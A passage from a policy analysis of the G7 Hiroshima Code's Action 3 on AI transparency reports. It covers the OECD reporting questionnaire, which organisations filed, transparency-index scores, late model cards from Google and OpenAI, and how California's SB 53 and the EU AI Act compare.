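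The OECD has improved on question 3a in several ways. It now asks for links to the public documents. It has added an option for plain-language summaries, which makes it easy to see which companies offer one. The option on capabilities also covers inappropriate uses, which are not in Action 3's list of contents. The phrase "at or before major product releases" adds a standard for timing that Action 3 lacks, though companies don't have to meet it.

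Other changes make the answers less informative. Question 15 combines two questions but has only one set of boxes. A developer with a 300-page card that only specialists can follow would have to answer yes to one half and no to the other, and will presumably tick "yes". The words "any of your AI products" allow a company with ten models to tick every box in 15.A if one of them has a good card. Version 1 referred to "details and results" of evaluations, while the new option refers to a summary.

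The OECD also dropped the sub-question on how reports reflect new significant releases, which had revealed the difference between OpenAI and Anthropic. Under 15.B, both companies could tick "at or before major product releases", and readers would have no reason to suspect that they mean different things by it. Tick-boxes make organisations easier to compare, but here they would hide this difference, which is the most useful fact. A company can still explain its answer in an optional comment.

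Two neighbouring questions could cause confusion. Question 18, which the OECD recommends to model developers, is about the sources of training data, which Action 3 does not cover. Question 9.A has a separate box for model cards, listed as one way to promote lawful data use. A company could tick that box for a card that describes training data but contains very little about what the model can do.

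### Who has filed

On 30 November 2026 the OECD's public list contained 60 submissions, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. Sixteen organisations filed in both years, so the list covers 44 organisations, counting the Canadian telecoms company TELUS and its subsidiary TELUS Digital separately. The OECD published 31 of the 2026 submissions on 2 October, after adding none in the previous nine months.

Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are listed for both 2025 and 2026. Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is dated 18 April 2025. Google appears to have filed again in 2026, but the entry that seems to be Google's has no company name. Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, filed for the first time in 2026.

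The pledges that accompanied version 2.0 have been a poor guide to who would file. More than 50 organisations promised in May 2026 to complete the new questionnaire, and only about 20 of them had a 2026 submission in the list by the end of November. (Anthropic filed without appearing among the pledges.) Two of the missing organisations matter most for frontier models:

- Amazon filed on 31 October 2025 and pledged to use the new version, but has no submission from 2026.
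- Mistral AI, the French developer, made the same pledge and has never filed.

They may just be late, since the OECD accepts submissions all year and asked for them by 1 September only so that it could include them in its next analysis. But Amazon's 12 months ran out at the end of October, so the OECD could now remove it from the brand page. It could also remove the other eight organisations that filed in 2025 and have not filed again, including SoftBank, Preferred Networks and AI21 Labs.

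Meta and xAI appear neither in the list of submissions nor among the pledges, so they have given no account, in this framework, of when they publish model cards and what they put in them. They may still publish them, because a company can do so without telling the OECD. No Chinese organisation appears in the list either. The OECD accepts submissions only from certain jurisdictions, so not every absence is a company's own choice.

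Most of the organisations that did file are far from the frontier of AI development. Those that filed in 2026 include the advertising company Criteo, the consultancy Artefact, Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea and RATP, which runs much of the public transport in Paris. No French organisation filed in the first year, but ten of the 19 newcomers in 2026 were French, probably in large part because the launch was in Paris under a French presidency.

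These submissions can be useful to patients or passengers, who may care more about how a local organisation uses AI than about who trained the model, and to small companies, which can copy one another's practices. But the Code is for developers of the most advanced systems, and an organisation that only uses other companies' models has no new model to publish a transparency report about. It can tick "not applicable" under question 15 and still be counted in the total number of submissions.

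The total is therefore a poor measure of how much the public can learn about frontier models. If forty more schools and consultancies filed next year, the number of participating organisations would nearly double, but the public would learn nothing more about models from Meta or xAI. Submissions already rose from 25 in 2025 to 35 in 2026, even as the number from the five largest American developers in the list (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) fell from five to four.

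## Has Action 3 made developers more open?

There is little sign so far that Action 3 has led developers to publish more about their models than they would have anyway. The evidence comes from studies of the OECD submissions and of what developers publish when they release a model.

### What researchers found in the submissions

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025) analysed 20 submissions. According to *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary on the OECD's website, companies that serve consumers publish model cards or system cards, while those that supply other businesses disclose information mainly through contracts. A contract may well give a bank more information than a card would, such as error rates on its own kind of loan application. But only the bank receives that information, and Action 3 calls for public reports.

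Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the first 19 participants, mostly Japanese companies and four American ones, about why they had taken part. Some wanted to show governments that they were ready for regulation, and others had business customers or job-seeking students in mind. Several had not known whether to write about a particular model or company policy. Many said that preparing the answers, which forced departments to agree on terms and responsibilities, was as valuable as publishing them. This internal agreement benefits the companies rather than the public.

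The fullest review is by Bogen and colleagues, who read 24 submissions, received 110 responses to a survey of people who work on AI, and interviewed some of those involved. Thirteen submissions described company-wide practices, ten mixed company policy with details of particular models, and only one was mainly about models. Companies described their red-teaming but rarely gave error rates or test scores. Most did not clearly separate current practices from plans, so a reader could mistake a pilot project for normal practice.

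Some foundation model developers mostly linked to their own cards and policies. Bogen and colleagues observe that the companies under the heaviest scrutiny may give less detail, even though they are best able to provide it. This matters less for Action 3, where the system cards contain the details, than for the other actions, where the links may not lead to a comparable document.

Version 2.0 of the OECD's questionnaire fixed some of these problems, but *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) found a gap in it. The study collected 539 public documents from 200 large listed companies, including the 100 largest in the world. Of those 100, 32 did not acknowledge any AI risk. Seventy-one reported at least one measure against AI risks, but companies rarely said which risk a measure was for. Version 2.0 doesn't ask them to, and a company can complete it without naming the risks it faces.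 A reader may therefore learn that a company filters its model's output but not whether the filter is meant to stop weapons advice or fraud.

The 32 silent companies are not evidence about version 2.0, because the researchers did most of their searching in January and February 2026, before the OECD launched it. Their sample also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not listed on a stock exchange.

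### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best-known measure of what developers publish is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and other universities score companies on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). Much of that fall does not reflect a loss of openness.

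Part of the fall comes from a change in the companies scored. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell from about 55 to 49, only about a third of the overall 17-point drop. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged just over 21. The companies that left the index had scored above average.

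The indicators also changed. Of the 100, 55 were new, 36 were altered, and only nine stayed the same. Some became stricter. For example, a developer could once earn a point with a vague description of its model's capabilities, but now had to list the ones it had specifically trained for. A company that published exactly the same information as the year before could therefore lose points. Stanford University (2025) also warns about comparing the averages.

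Even so, seven of the nine repeat companies scored lower, and some of them did become less open. Meta fell from 60 to 31. It had described which behaviours it permitted and restricted in Llama 2, but for Llama 4 it published neither a similar description nor a technical report. Mistral fell from 55 to 18, though it had written its own report for the index in 2024, while the researchers had to compile its 2025 report from public material. IBM rose from 64 to 95.

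The total score is a poor guide to Action 3 because a third of the indicators concern data, computing power and other inputs that the G7 did not ask about. A few individual indicators are much closer to Action 3's wording.

| What the company disclosed about its main model in 2025 | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Permitted and prohibited uses | 13 |
| Capability evaluations, published at release | 12 |
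| The risks it considered | 9 |
| Risk evaluations, published at release | 4 |
| Tests of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its risk evaluations | 1 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

Companies are most open about what helps them sell the model or protects them in court. Wan and colleagues note that capability scores are good marketing, while published risk results could help someone sue. Four companies published risk evaluations at release: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Google was not one of them, although it had sent the OECD its submission in April 2025.

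The December 2025 edition is still the latest, so the index cannot yet show what happened after new laws took effect in 2026.

### Late and missing cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. It told the news site TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish documentation when the model became generally available. Action 3 has no deadline, so Google did not break its terms, but people were using the model during those weeks without a model card.

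OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card and said there would not be one, because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". This was consistent with the rule OpenAI gave the OECD the next day. Under that rule, OpenAI could decide that GPT-4.1 needed no card, even though it was better at programming than the model many of its customers were using.

A case from February 2026 is harder to defend. Google upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think, which then scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework calls for evaluations when an update brings a material increase in performance. For *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Model Republic asked whether Google had published any. Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that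 its further tests had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a model card. Model Republic inferred that the upgraded Deep Think had been running on 3.1 Pro all along.

If that is right, users had access to the model for a week before its model card existed. If Google's first answer is right, there is still a problem, because a system that more than doubles its score on a hard reasoning test is a significant release on any ordinary reading, whatever model it runs on. Further testing doesn't satisfy a duty to report publicly if nobody outside Google can read the results.

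In each case, the company argued that the release did not need a new card, or did not need one yet. Action 3 did not require Google or OpenAI to convince anyone else of this.

Leading Chinese developers rarely publish safety results for their models. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result that the researchers could match to a specific model, and only nine had one by launch. The companies may have run other tests privately. The count also includes minor models and some that are older than the Code, so the percentage could be low even for a company that documented every major release.

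### Should anyone compare the answers?

Bogen and colleagues want the OECD to collect more quantitative data and to have companies disclose which parts of a submission an independent auditor has checked, when, and what the auditor found. They also want readers to be able to filter submissions by type and size of company. Their best argument is that a company with excellent practices gains little from reporting them if readers cannot tell it apart from a mediocre one, and that mediocre companies have good reason to prefer that readers can't tell the difference.

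System cards don't solve this problem. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) found in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* that developers often test different things, and that even when they report the same benchmark, they may use different versions, tools or settings.

Saeri and colleagues cite climate reporting as a precedent. When the United Kingdom made listed companies publish their emissions in annual reports, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because that reporting was compulsory and emissions are measured in the same unit at every company, whereas red-teaming results depend on who attacked the model and how hard they tried.

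Many participants dislike ranking submissions. At a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, researchers presented a draft system for scoring them, and several participants strongly objected. They feared that scores would discourage some companies from submitting and encourage the rest to write for a high score. *G7 AI transparency reporting* also records a worry that ranking could "penalise honesty".

Comparing developers' published results could discourage openness. Suppose one developer hires skilled attackers for a month and reports that they got past its safeguards 12% of the time, while another runs a quick test and reports 2%. A simple league table would rank the second developer higher, even though its test was less thorough. The first might then withhold its figure the next year, or not file a report at all, since nobody has to. Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process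 Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025) welcomed the prospect of comparable reports, but described the reporting as voluntary and at each organisation's discretion.

The Transparency Index, which has ranked companies since 2023, gives some evidence on both sides. In 2024, companies responded to it by disclosing new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. No one has shown that the OECD framework achieved as much. In 2025, however, only seven of the 23 companies contacted agreed to write a report, down from 14 the year before. That fits the fear that rankings deter companies from taking part, although the companies gave other reasons. One said its team was too busy, and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer.

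The index also avoids the worst of the problem with the two red-teamers, because both developers would earn a point for publishing their results, however bad. The OECD could similarly ask large model developers, but not schools or consultancies, for figures and the methods behind them. Audits are even easier to reconcile with the participants' objection, because an auditor can confirm that a company does what it says without ranking it against others.

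### Was the Code the cause?

Some developers publish thorough cards, but it is hard to credit Action 3 for them because OpenAI's GPT-4 card and the White House commitments came before the Code.

The index scores are weak evidence of the Code's effect. The average rose from 37 in October 2023, the month of the Code, to 58 the following May, but Wan and colleagues attribute much of the rise to a change in their method, as they had begun asking companies for information that was not yet public. The later fall is also weak evidence against the Code, for the reasons given above. Stanford University's summary concludes that openness depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, not on industry-wide incentives. If so, a voluntary code addressed to the whole industry has not changed much.

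Legal deadlines seem to have had more effect. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, though these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and truly independent audits. As risk policies, the frameworks fall under Action 5 more than Action 3. *MÖVE* (2026), a German study, provides a smaller example. It scored 39 models against 21 documentation criteria drawn from the EU AI Act. The average was 64%, and the highest score, 90%, went to Apertus 70B, which its Swiss developers had designed with the Act in mind.

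### What the law requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and most of it took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first broad state law of its kind, according to the National Law Review. The EU's duties for general-purpose models, a category similar to foundation models, began in August 2025, and penalties became possible a year later.

| | Action 3 | SB 53 | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
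|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Nobody; addressed to developers of "advanced AI systems" | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Providers of models on the EU market; extra duties for models with systemic risk |
| What the public gets | Capabilities, limitations, suitable and unsuitable uses, risk evaluations, red-teaming | Release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions; from large developers, also summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role | A summary of the training data |
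| What only authorities or customers get | Nothing specified | Authorities: serious incidents; large developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from in-house use | Authorities: technical documentation on request, serious incidents. Companies building on the model: its capabilities and limitations |
| Deadline for the public report | None | At or before deployment of a new or substantially modified model | When the model goes on the market |
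| Maximum penalty | None | $1 million per violation, for large developers | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 sets the deadline that Action 3 lacks, and developers can meet it with a system card. It also replaces "significant" with a threshold of computing power, so a developer cannot avoid the requirement just by saying that its model is not at the frontier. Outsiders will struggle to check whether a model meets the threshold. Only IBM and Writer told the Transparency Index how much computing power they had used to train their main models. Developers might also still be able to use some form of Google's "experimental" argument, because the law does not count sharing a model mainly to develop or evaluate it as deployment.

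The California report covers much less than Action 3. Its risk summaries concern only catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and the report doesn't have to cover bias, privacy or ordinary limitations. For example, a hospital in Cardiff could find out from it whether a speech model supports Welsh, but not how well the model handles the language.

Training data, which Action 3 leaves out, is the only thing the EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to describe to the public. Information about capabilities and limitations, the main subject of Action 3, goes to regulators and to companies that build on the model. The Act's Code of Practice encourages companies to consider publishing more but does not require it. A bank that builds a loan assistant on a model therefore learns about the model's capabilities and limitations, but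 its customers have to rely on whatever the developer chooses to publish.

Under SB 53, a developer can be fined for breaking its own safety commitments. In an early accusation under the law, in February 2026, a watchdog group said OpenAI had done this when it released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune reported that fines could run to millions of dollars (Nolan, 2026). The dispute was over whether the model's hacking ability called for extra safeguards. OpenAI replied that its framework required them only for models that could also work independently over long periods, and cited tests in its system card as evidence that this one could not. OpenAI has also said that it has no definitive way to measure a model's ability to work independently over long periods.

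Whoever is right, the card gave both sides something specific to argue about. The same card would have satisfied Action 3, but under the Code alone the watchdog could only have complained. Anthropic wants a federal law requiring developers to publish system cards at deployment and update them after substantial changes, which would make much of Action 3 a legal duty.

Action 3 has had a clearer influence on the wording of other documents. Singapore is not in the G7, but its testing framework, AI Verify, uses almost exactly the words of Action 3 in its instruction that companies make their reports clear enough for deployers and users to interpret a system's output. It also repeats the G7's line about "robust documentation processes". Singapore added protection for intellectual property, which Action 3 lacks, and listed the origin of training data as evidence that a company might provide.

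A company using AI Verify ticks "yes", "no" or "not applicable" for each step and explains its answer where necessary. Unlike the OECD's questionnaire, the checklist specifies the documentary evidence that should support each answer, and Singapore also intends it for external auditors. But the separate step on publishing model cards and system cards applies only where the public interest warrants it or a card would help to build trust, so a company has wide discretion to decide that its system doesn't need one.
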